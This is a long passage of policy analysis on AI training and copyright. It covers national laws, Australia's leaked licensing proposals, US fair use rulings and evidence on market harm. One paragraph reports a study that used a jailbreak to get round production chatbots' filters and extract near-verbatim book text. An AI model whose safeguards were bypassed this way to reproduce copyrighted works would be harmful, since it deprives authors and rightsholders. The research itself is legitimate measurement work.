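An extended licence therefore works like an opt-out system in which developers pay a fee. By paying the society, a developer also gets permission to use works whose owners cannot be traced. The News/Media Alliance's coalition opposed such licences because it saw this as another way of taking works without asking. CISAC's endorsement of collective management does not specify which of these models it would accept.

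The difference comes partly from how each trade already works. Songwriters are used to a society licensing their music to every radio station at the same rate. Novelists sell their books one contract at a time and often compete on a distinctive voice, so they have more to lose from a standard fee. The antitrust exemption suggested by the White House would suit groups that want to bargain together and still be free to refuse.

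The Authors Alliance rejects much of the case for restricting training. It supports authors, many of them academics, who want their work to circulate widely. It filed a brief in the OpenAI case against the market dilution theory. Kang says authors build on existing works and need fair use for learning, research and creative reuse. She quotes the brief's warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Using Joan Didion as an example, the Justice Department similarly argued that a later plaintiff could use the theory against a human writer who learned from a rival.

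That is a real risk, although a court could limit the theory to copying on an industrial scale. The Alliance's members also tend to have different interests from the Guild's. A salaried professor gains when more people can use her book and may lose nothing if a model is trained on it, while a full-time novelist depends on sales.

The interests of creators and the companies that own their copyrights also differ, though this gets less attention. A consent rule protects the rightsholder, who is often not the person who made the work. A newspaper can usually license its archive without asking the staff reporters who wrote it, and a record label may be able to do the same with a singer's recordings. Complete Music Update raises the question of who makes the AI deals in music and how individual artists and songwriters get paid. Universal's deal with Udio settled the company's own claims, but a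 songwriter cannot tell from that alone how much she will receive. A rule requiring the author's own agreement would help her more, but it would make licensing slower and more expensive.

### Washington's role abroad

American studios, labels and publishers have relied on their government for decades to defend copyright in other countries. They earn much of their income abroad, where local law determines what people have to pay for. Only governments can bring a case at the WTO, so a studio that thinks a foreign law breaks the TRIPS agreement has to persuade the US government, or another one, to act.

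Congress created Special 301 in 1988 to press other countries to protect intellectual property. Each year the US Trade Representative reviews how well they do so and publishes a list of those that fall short. Industry groups send in complaints, and countries on the list risk losing trade benefits. The Digital Creators Coalition still wants copyright to be "a top priority for international engagement and economic diplomacy".

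The US government has used trade pressure against a fair use proposal. In 2019, the US Trade Representative opened a review of South Africa's duty-free access to the American market after a coalition of US copyright industries complained about a South African bill that would have introduced a form of fair use, among other exceptions. In 2026, the US commerce secretary urged the G20 to embrace fair use, at a meeting to which the US had not invited South Africa.

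The Justice Department had also leaned towards copyright owners at home. NOTUS cites Donald Verrilli, solicitor general (the government's lead advocate before the Supreme Court) from 2011 to 2016. Before joining the government, he represented the film studio MGM in *Grokster*, a case about file-sharing services that the studio won unanimously.

If Washington now promotes exceptions for AI training, rightsholders could no longer count on American trade pressure to deter foreign governments from letting developers train for free. Those governments could also quote the Justice Department's brief to argue that the law should not count lost training fees as a harm. The United States would be unlikely to bring a WTO case against an exception it had recommended. The EU or Japan could still bring one, but American companies have less influence with their governments.

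They could also no longer cite their own country as an example. In its October letter, the News/Media Alliance's coalition warned Australia against falling "out of step with the US", which it said does not allow "unfettered use" of copyrighted works for training. That description of the law is defensible because American courts have not settled the question. But the Justice Department had argued almost the opposite seven weeks earlier, and any Australian minister could point that out.

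Rightsholders would fare worst if American negotiators treated strict copyright rules as trade barriers, as the technology association CCIA wants. Negotiators would then use the tools that once pushed countries towards stronger copyright to push some of them towards weaker protection. Lutnick did not go that far in the published parts of his speech, and he also asked countries to protect foreign companies' intellectual property. Washington could end up helping a record label fight a pirate site in Brazil while opposing the label's request that Brazil require consent for AI training.

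## Where other G20 governments stand

At Chapel Hill, China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called for protecting intellectual property while sharing the results of AI research. He also defended open-source development and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for setting AI standards, according to the Yicai news report *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

Jiang's call for AI developers to share what they know is in tension with Lutnick's defence of trade secrets. Yicai's report includes no remark from him about training AI on creators' work. Since 2023, China's rules have required providers of public generative AI services to respect intellectual property rights in their training data, but they do not settle whether unlicensed training violates those rights.

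Japan, represented by its minister Ryosei Akazawa, already has the law closest to what Reuters understood Lutnick to want. The British government published the G20 statement on its website two days after the meeting, without commenting on copyright. Pillar 4 leaves the matter to each member, so national law is a better guide to these governments' positions than their ministers' remarks in North Carolina.

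### One novel under five sets of rules

Suppose a company buys an e-book of a novel, copies the file and uses it to train a commercial language model. It does all the copying in one country and does not ask the novelist for permission. The novelist has never published any notice about AI.

In Japan, an AI company can probably train on a novel without the novelist's permission. Article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows people to use a work for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve "enjoying" what the work expresses. Reading a novel counts as enjoying it, but using a program to extract statistical patterns from it does not. The article covers commercial uses, requires no payment, and has no opt-out, so the novelist could not stop the training merely by objecting.

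Japan's exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The agency also thinks that a developer who trains a model to reproduce an author's expression loses the exception, because the developer then also has an "enjoyment" purpose. Japanese rightsholders dispute how far the exception reaches. In October 2025 CODA, an anti-piracy body whose members include Studio Ghibli, asked OpenAI to stop using its members' works to train the video model Sora 2 without permission.

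In the European Union, the company can also train on the novel, but only because neither the novelist nor her publisher has opted out. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that right. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable so that a crawler can detect it. If either had made a valid reservation, the company would need a licence.

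In practice, it can be hard to tell what counts as machine-readable. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer whose picture was in the LAION image dataset. The website hosting the picture prohibited automated use in a notice written in ordinary English, but the court did not think software could have acted on such a notice in 2021. Software that can process ordinary English is now common, so the same notice might count as machine-readable today.

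### The Munich ruling and the reach of EU law

Article 4 of the EU copyright directive covers copying for analysis, but a model that can reproduce a work from its training data raises a separate problem. GEMA, the German society that licenses songwriters' music, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no lyrics and that users are responsible for what they ask for.

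The Regional Court in Munich ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and held that the memorised text was a copy even though it existed only as numbers spread across the models' parameters. The court accepted that the mining exception can cover the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but held that it did not cover lyrics that stayed in the finished model, because keeping them there was not analysis. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output.

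On this reasoning, the company with the novel could comply with Article 4 and still infringe copyright if its model had memorised long passages. The European exception therefore gives developers considerably less protection than its text suggests. But the ruling came from a court of first instance and was open to appeal. It also concerned lyrics that GEMA could show the models reproduced, so it offers little guidance on cases where no part of the novel can be recovered from the model.

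An English judge had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a week earlier. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law because the model did not store the photographs used to train it. The decisions do not strictly conflict, since the courts considered different models and statutes, but they show that judges can disagree about what a trained model contains. A G20 statement about "exceptions" would not help judges resolve that question.

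The EU has no fair use doctrine, and its AI Act applies copyright duties to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the provider trained it (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). The binding part of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including reservations under Article 4. According to Recital 106, this should apply wherever the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage from laxer rules abroad.

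A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty by itself. Bibi, the Frankfurt lawyer, took the more traditional view that European law can regulate only the output of a model trained outside the EU. Both positions can be right, since a regulator can make respect for opt-outs a condition of selling a model in Europe without treating copying in Texas as infringement. The novelist would gain only indirectly, because the European Commission enforces these duties and she cannot. Since August 2026, the Act has given the Commission power to fine providers that breach them.

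If European regulators applied the recital strictly, American developers would have to honour European reservations even if they won their fair use cases at home. That would limit what Washington could gain by persuading individual G20 members to loosen their laws.

### Britain, India and Brazil

In the United Kingdom, a company needs a licence to train a commercial model on copyrighted works, because the exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. A copyright holder can therefore refuse or set a price. To win a claim over unlicensed training, the holder would have to show that the copying took place in the UK. Getty Images dropped its main training claim against Stability AI because it could not show this.

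The British government proposed in December 2024 to replace this rule with a European-style exception and opt-out. Ministers dropped the plan because of strong opposition from creative industries, according to the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) says Paul McCartney and Elton John contributed to the campaign. The law still requires a licence, but most training takes place in other countries. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency from the United States next, has already considered and dropped a policy similar to the American request.

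India has considered going further than any of these countries in one respect, by removing copyright holders' right to refuse AI training on their works. In December 2025, a committee of India's industry department proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work to which they had lawful access. Developers would pay royalties based on the revenue from their AI systems, at rates set by a government-appointed body. A new central organisation would collect the royalties and distribute them to copyright holders.

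Under the plan, the company would not have to find the novelist, and the plan would pay her even if she had never heard of it. Its weak point is the rate, a percentage of revenue, which doesn't measure what one novel contributed. The new body would therefore need another rule for dividing the money, and authors could not reject a poor result.

India has not moved forward with its proposed licence for AI training, according to the Digital Creators Coalition, which says the US government, creators and the technology sector all opposed it. Creators' groups wanted to keep the right to refuse, while Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had argued within the committee for a text and data mining exception. The coalition quotes Nasscom's warning that legislation might displace commercial deals "that are quietly working", which is a good argument for waiting. Without the new licence,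 an AI company would have to rely on India's fair dealing provision for private use and research, and it is doubtful that this covers a commercial product. The news agency ANI raised that question in a 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI in the Delhi High Court.

Brazil's current law requires an author's prior and express authorisation to use their work. An AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, would add rules specifically for AI training. Developers would have to disclose which protected works they had used. Research institutions, museums, archives and libraries could mine works for non-commercial purposes, but commercial developers would have to pay an amount based partly on their size and their systems' effect on competition.

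The Senate's text also lets rightsholders prohibit the use of their works. A lawyer for the company could read this as an opt-out, since a right to prohibit suggests that use is allowed until someone objects. The novelist's lawyer could answer that the older rule of prior authorisation still applies. The bill leaves unclear whether the company must first get permission or the novelist must first object.

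Another clause limits payment to Brazilians and to foreigners whose countries offer Brazilians equivalent protection. If American courts hold that training is fair use, Brazilian authors will have no right to payment in the United States, so American authors might receive nothing in Brazil. The US government's position in the OpenAI lawsuits could therefore cost American authors money abroad.

The answers for the company and the novelist come out as follows. The Indian and Brazilian rows describe proposals, not current law.

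| Place | Can the company train without asking? | Can the novelist refuse? | Must the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, within limits | Not by objecting alone | No |
| European Union | Yes, if there is no valid reservation | Yes, in machine-readable form | Only if it needs a licence |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Whatever the licence says |
| India, 2025 proposal | Yes | No | Yes, at a set rate |
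| Brazil, Senate bill of 2024 | Disputable | Yes | Yes, with conditions for foreigners |

Japan is the only one of the five where the company could train for free over the novelist's objection, though the statute there still protects her against unreasonable harm.

### Australia before September

Australia seemed the G20 member most likely to change its law after Chapel Hill. Under its present law, the company would be in the same position as in Britain, because commercial training does not fit comfortably within fair dealing.

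In 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, suggested a fair dealing exception for text and data mining, according to the law firm Thomsons. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled it out that October. The Attorney-General's Department objected that the exception would let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission". In the same announcement, it said it would examine whether to create a "paid collective licensing framework" for AI.

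The refusal was therefore narrower than many creators thought. The government had rejected letting developers train on copyrighted works for free, but it was still considering schemes that would let them pay to use works without asking each author's permission. In April 2026 it repeated that it was not considering a text and data mining exception, according to the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

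Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Treasurer Jim Chalmers that month. He had asked to discuss barriers to training in Australia, "particularly copyright reform", according to official briefing notes quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*. By July, AI companies were proposing a fund for creative workers. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to be able to train its models legally in Australia before its stock market listing.

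The other inducement was investment. Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) noted that one politician called the proposal a "dirty deal". The governing Labor Party was split over it, according to Stanciuc's *Australia AI copyright fight* (2026).

Creators also organised an open letter to the government, which gathered more than 7,000 signatures, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026). APRA AMCOS, which licenses songwriters' music in Australia and New Zealand, led the campaign. Its chief executive, Dean Ormston, accused the large platforms of lobbying governments instead of negotiating, and said they had "not once" come to the table.

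Leah Flanagan, who directs the organisation's Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander programmes, objected that some recordings carry cultural knowledge that communities govern through their own protocols, and that some were never available for commercial use on any terms. Higher payments would not resolve this objection. Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, adds that much First Nations cultural knowledge falls outside copyright altogether, so a consent rule based on copyright would not cover it.

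Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese seemed to side with creators in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. He said no company should use Australian books, music, art or news for AI "without the artist's control", as quoted in AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). He said this included control over the price and called anything less "theft".

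Taken literally, this ruled out a statutory licence, under which the law, not the artist, sets the price. Yet Rowland's consultation included statutory licensing, along with collective licensing and voluntary arrangements, according to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*. Industry Minister Tim Ayres described the government's job as breaking a "stalemate", and the government wanted to "unlock AI training in Australia". The new laws did not yet exist, although the title of Morrow's article suggests they did. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) more accurately called copyright reform unresolved.

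### The leaked proposals

On 15 September, David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled screenshots of a confidential consultation document, "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the document's two options.

One approach would be a safe harbour, which protects a company from being sued if it meets certain conditions. Once an AI company had made financial deals with enough rights companies, it could train on any Australian material that its owner had not "digitally" protected. The other would use extended collective licensing, in which AI companies would sign deals with collecting societies and similar organisations, and the deals would also cover non-members' works. Under both, creators who did not want their work used would have to protect it themselves.

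The News/Media Alliance and its allies, citing press reports, described another version of the safe harbour, which would protect developers in exchange for either a set number of deals or payments into a funding pool. A pool is simpler for a developer, which pays one sum and does not have to find individual rights holders. But it does not tie creators' payments to the use of their works. A statutory licence sets a rate for that use, while the size of a pool could depend on what ministers and companies agreed. Someone would then have to decide whether a novelist's share depended on her sales, the length of her book or only on whether she had applied.

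For the same novel, payment would depend on the design. If the company trained in Australia under the version based on deals, it might sign with several large publishers and then use an independently published novel without paying its author. Under the collective option, a society might collect money for her, but she would have to claim it. With a pool, she could receive a payment unconnected to her book.

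Michaelia Cash, the opposition's spokesperson on legal affairs, called the plan a mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on", which the government had ruled out. Her description is accurate for the independent novelist under the version based on deals. It fits the collective option less well, because a developer would have to pay for access and the money could reach people who don't belong to the society.

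Pocock accused the government of saying one thing in public and another in consultation. The document lists "compensation" and "control" among its principles, and ministers said they wanted creators to have both. But an opt-out gives authors no say over the price unless they act, which is hard to reconcile with Albanese's speech.

None of this shows that Lutnick's appeal changed Australian policy. The document came to light 13 days after his speech, but the government had been discussing paid collective licences since October 2025. Companies had asked for reform by April, and three licensing models were already under consultation in July. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that Parliament had also set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August. No published account says that Australian officials drafted or changed a proposal because of the G20 meeting.

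### What the companies and Canberra each want

The dispute is more about where developers use Australian writing than whether they can use it. The parliamentary committee noted that developers were training overseas on Australian content without paying its creators. Because copyright is territorial, a stricter Australian law would not stop this, nor would a looser one by itself get the creators paid for it.

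The Australian government can offer AI companies permission to train in the country, and the companies can offer data centres in return. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss local training if negotiations could not get past the copyright barriers. Ormston replied that investment "is not investment" if it is conditional on a country rewriting its property law.

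The companies' behaviour weakens the threat somewhat. In the same week, Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal and will reportedly lease part of a proposed $32 billion site in Queensland. Information Age reports that, unless the law changes, Anthropic is expected to run its Claude models there but not train them. A country can therefore attract part of the industry without changing its copyright law, though it might still lose the training work. Its government has to weigh the value of that work against the rights it would have to weaken.

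OpenAI also rejected the comparison with music streaming. According to Abu-Fadel, it told the committee that Spotify should expect to license songs because it mainly distributes them unaltered. The distinction holds in that training does not deliver the song to a listener, but it does not address Ormston's offer to negotiate a price for training itself.

### The letters from abroad

Foreign groups wrote to Albanese on 19 October, 22 October and 2 November. An Australian safe harbour would affect them because it would cover works from every country. The News/Media Alliance coalition warned that Australia could become a place to "launder infringement worldwide". Victoria Oakley, head of the recording industry body IFPI, said "You just need one safe harbour" when she made the same point a few weeks later.

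If one country with a broad exception were enough to do the damage, most of it would already have been done, because Japan has had such an exception since 2019. Developers also train in the United States, assuming it is lawful there. An Australian safe harbour would matter most if American courts ruled against them, because companies could then move to a friendly, English-speaking country. Investors might value that option even if no company ever used it.

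All 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance, a British federation, signed a letter against the opt-out. They pointed to LAION-5B, a dataset of almost 6 billion images, and argued that no creator could find and withdraw every copy of their work from collections of that size. An opt-out system could reduce the burden by letting creators register a work once and requiring developers to recognise its copies. Such systems exist for music and video on large platforms, but they are less reliable for a paragraph of prose or a cropped photograph.

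The legal objections were more serious. The News/Media Alliance coalition said the reported plans would clearly violate the Berne Convention, TRIPS, a later treaty on digital copyright and the free trade agreement between Australia and the United States. "Clearly" is too strong, because the plans have no legislative text and include payment and an opt-out, both of which help an exception pass the three-step test. Allowing unpaid use of all works except those covered by a few large deals would be harder to defend.

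The Digital Creators Coalition added a narrower and better argument about the funding pool. The trade agreement requires national treatment, but if the fund paid only Australians, an American novelist's book would be used for training and she would get nothing. The government could meet this objection by opening the fund to foreigners, but it would then have to divide the same money among authors from much of the world, which would make the scheme less appealing as support for Australian culture.

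The coalition also claimed that the proposals would breach G20 "commitments to respect copyright and consent", but did not say which text it meant. The Chapel Hill ministers recognised consent as one of several tools and left each member to decide how to apply it to AI, so Australia would not contradict their statement by adopting an opt-out through its own parliament. The coalition presented mild diplomatic wording as a commitment, which supports The Next Web's view of how people use G20 texts, at least for lobby groups.

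The same letter said that Australia stood "virtually alone" in pursuing such schemes, and that Chile, Colombia, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had considered and rejected weaker protection. But it conceded that a few countries had adopted exceptions for training. It also noted that the Productivity Commission, which had suggested an exception in 2025, now recommended waiting three years before creating one.

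### The committee's report and the wait for a bill

The parliamentary committee favoured payment but did not choose a scheme. In early advice on 12 October, it recommended a review of copyright settings. Its opposition co-chair, Senator Jonno Duniam, said copyright holders needed control over their material and compensation for its use, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

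The final report followed on 24 November with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Under Recommendation 31, the government would make it "easier and fairer" for rightsholders to get paid when AI companies train large language models in Australia, and impose strong penalties on companies that do not comply. Related recommendations are for transparency about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses.

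Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, notes that the committee did not explain how payment would work, and that it wanted both stronger copyright and a country attractive to AI investors. The words "in Australia" also appear to limit the recommendation, so that a developer that trained in Texas on Australian novels would owe nothing under it. In its release *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, APRA AMCOS nevertheless welcomed the report for finding that creators must keep control of their work. By then it had started a public campaign, "Not theirs to take", with a petition and letters to members of parliament, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026).

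A former head of Australia's competition regulator urged the government to rethink its proposed AI copyright reforms and warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). He preferred licensing negotiations or a decision by the courts. A challenge would probably rest on the constitution's rule that the federal parliament may acquire property only on "just terms". A safe harbour that let companies use some authors' works without paying would be more vulnerable to such a challenge than a licence with a fair rate.

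On 20 November, Shine Lawyers opened an investigation into a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal sees a tension between such a lawsuit and the committee's approach, because a payment scheme assumes that training may go ahead for a fee, while the claimants would argue that it should not have happened without consent. The two can coexist if a new law covers only future training and leaves past training to the courts. The claimants may also have Getty's problem, since they would probably have to prove that the companies copied their works in Australia.

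By early December 2026, the government was still consulting and had not chosen any of the options. It expected to have draft legislation in early 2027. Rowland's office has said only that any change should provide "meaningful control and fair compensation", which could describe either of the leaked options or a plain licensing rule. The key detail in the draft will be how it treats authors who take no action.

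### American trade pressure

The most specific allegation that the US has pressured another government over its AI copyright plans concerns India. The Digital Creators Coalition lists the US government among the opponents of India's compulsory licence, but cites no document or date and names no official. Because the coalition itself campaigns against such licences, its claim needs stronger evidence.

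An American objection to the Indian plan is plausible because the plan went against almost every American interest. It would have charged OpenAI and Google a share of their revenue, and American studios and publishers would have lost the right to refuse the use of their works for AI training. A US official could therefore object to it without choosing between the technology companies and Hollywood. For that reason, even a confirmed objection would be little evidence of whether Washington is ready to press other countries to accept fair use.

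In Brazil, the United States has used formal trade pressure for its older aim of strengthening intellectual property protection. In July 2025, the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazilian trade practices under Section 301, a law that allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to unfair treatment. Its complaints about intellectual property concerned matters such as counterfeit goods, piracy and slow patent examination, not payment for AI training. The investigation also covered digital trade, so the United States could use it to challenge a Brazilian rule requiring such payment as a burden on American technology companies.

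The following month, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he thought discriminated against American technology firms. He did not single out copyright, but a government drafting a payment rule for AI would still have to consider the threat, since most of the companies that would pay are American.

In Australia, the reported pressure came from companies. So far, creators' groups opposing them have cited the trade agreement with the United States as a reason to reject the leaked plans, but only the US government could bring a formal case under it. The US government is unlikely to object that AI companies pay too little to train in Australia. It could more easily object to a fund reserved for Australians, because Lutnick had asked the G20 to protect foreigners' intellectual property.

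## What the evidence says where the two sides part

The American position depends on four claims that creators' groups reject: that training is fair use; that it does little harm to the market for books, news and music; that developers could not license works on the scale they need; and that permissive laws attract AI investment. Judges have begun to test the first claim. The other three are mostly questions of fact, and much of the evidence on them comes from people who stand to gain or lose from the answer.

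### Is training fair use under American law?

The administration says training AI on copyrighted works is generally fair use, and authors and publishers say it is not. By July 2026, American judges had ruled on the fair use defence in three AI training cases, according to *AI Copyright*, a presentation by University of Utah law professor Contreras (2026). An appeals court decided one of them in September.

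| Case | What the developer trained | Result on training |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | A legal search engine | Not fair use: trial court, February 2025; appeals court, September 2026 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Claude | Fair use: trial court, June 2025; later settled |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Llama | Fair use on the evidence presented: trial court, June 2025 |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* | Claude, on song lyrics | No ruling reported |
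| OpenAI litigation | The models behind ChatGPT | No ruling reported |

The *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings came two days apart from the same federal court in San Francisco. The developers won on training in both cases, but the judges' reasoning conflicted. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria thought Judge Alsup was wrong to compare training a model to teaching children in *Bartz*, because no child can compete with authors on the scale that a model can.

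Thirteen authors sued Meta, relying on two claims of harm. They said Llama could reproduce their books, but tests designed to extract text never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them. They also said they had lost licence fees, an argument Chhabria rejected as circular. He thought market dilution was the strongest argument, but the authors barely made it. Meta's expert examined sales of their books and found no sign that Llama's release had reduced them, and the authors offered no evidence to the contrary.

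Meta therefore won because of a gap in the evidence, and the ruling binds only those thirteen authors. Contreras sums up the ruling as a finding that training is "usually not fair use", which Meta escaped "due to poor lawyering". The "usually not fair use" part is only an aside by Chhabria about other cases. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) points out that neither judge gave developers general protection for the way they obtain works.

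The Copyright Office had published its own analysis six weeks earlier, in May 2025. It said that non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if the outputs contain none of the original works, but that copying from pirate sources to make competing content is unlikely to be if licences are reasonably available. Most commercial models fall somewhere between these two cases, so the report, which does not bind courts, helps a judge to frame the question more than to answer it.

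*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* has gone furthest. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions in plain language. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages from court judgments, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. The finished product showed users only passages from the judgments, which nobody owns.

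The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first left fair use to a jury, then changed his mind. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, Bibas (2025) held that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, agreed. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose" and wanted to be a direct competitor. It advertised against Westlaw and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched to it.

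How much this matters for chatbots is debatable. ROSS's system generated no new text, and the court "went out of its way" to say that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A model that drafts emails and explains chemistry also doesn't compete with any single book. But the court found ROSS's copying unfair even though no ROSS customer ever saw a headnote, which should worry OpenAI. That finding is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's view that market harm counts only when the author's expression reaches readers.

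ROSS had put the Justice Department's brief before the Third Circuit, and Thomson Reuters replied that the brief did not help ROSS's defence (Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*). ROSS lost, and the clerk gave it until 3 November to seek a rehearing (PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026)). The company has said it intends to go to the Supreme Court (PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026)).

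The lyrics case could produce the next ruling. Music publishers want Judge Eumi Lee to hold that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)). They argue that lyrics are useful as training data only for generating lyrics (Williams, *AI Litigation Tracker*). If they are right, the purpose of Anthropic's copying is much closer to the purpose of the original works than it was in *Bartz*. Anthropic replies that it collected the lyrics along with billions of other works, that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the answers in dispute (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)).

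Lee has given each side some encouragement. At one hearing she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). A California federal judge has also dismissed music publishers' claims covering more than 20,000 other songs, but allowed them to try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

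The OpenAI litigation is larger, combining about a dozen lawsuits (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The economist Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief for the plaintiffs, while several leading copyright professors, including Sag, formally supported neither party. Rijo reports that publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. US law lets the owner of a registered work claim at least $750 without proving a loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At the minimum, 10.8 million works would total $8.1 billion. The real figure would probably be lower, since many articles published together may count as one work.

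Stein's ruling should be more informative than the 2025 rulings because these plaintiffs, unlike those who sued Meta, have made competition from ChatGPT central to their case. It still won't settle the law, which would take decisions from the appeals courts in New York and California, and from the Supreme Court if they disagreed, unless Congress acted first. That process can take years. Oracle sued Google in 2010, and the Supreme Court decided the fair use question in 2021.

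### Do models harm the market for the works they learn from?

Developers say that a model doesn't replace anyone's book, while rightsholders say it costs them sales, licence fees and commissions. The evidence on each of these three harms is of a different kind.

A model that reproduces a book's text could replace the book. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured how much text from books several models had memorised. They gave each model a short passage from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. The models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely.

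Commercial chatbots have filters meant to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, found that the filters' effectiveness varied a great deal. Using a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, they extracted about 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% without a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

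These experiments measure what a determined researcher can extract, while OpenAI's figure of seven conversations in ten million measures what ordinary users receive, so both can be right. Lost sales from memorised text are probably small, because someone who wants to read Harry Potter has much easier ways to pirate it. Memorisation matters more for whether the model itself counts as a copy, which the Munich and London courts disagreed on.

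Newspapers have a related complaint about AI search, where the harm is easier to measure. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. The summary may not account for the whole gap, because people may ask different questions when one appears. The loss also comes from fetching and summarising current pages, so a ban on unlicensed training would leave much of it in place.

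**Lost licence fees.** This dispute is mostly legal, because both sides agree that developers pay for some material and not for the rest. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Judge Bibas, unlike Judges Alsup and Chhabria in other cases, thought that harm to a *potential* market for AI training data was enough to count against fair use (quoted in Sag 2025).

Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, takes the appeal ruling to mean that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. That reading goes too far, because Montgomery-Reeves relied on direct competition and similar purpose when she summarised the holding, and did not mention licences.

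Copyright Alliance (2026), a brief from a group that represents copyright owners, argues that "robust" licensing markets exist and that courts should count losses in those markets. But Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that licences bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, do not establish a broader market. The contracts could resolve part of this disagreement. If developers pay for text that they could lawfully collect without a deal, they are paying for permission. If they pay mainly for live feeds, clean files and the right to display articles, the deals are weak evidence of what training is worth.

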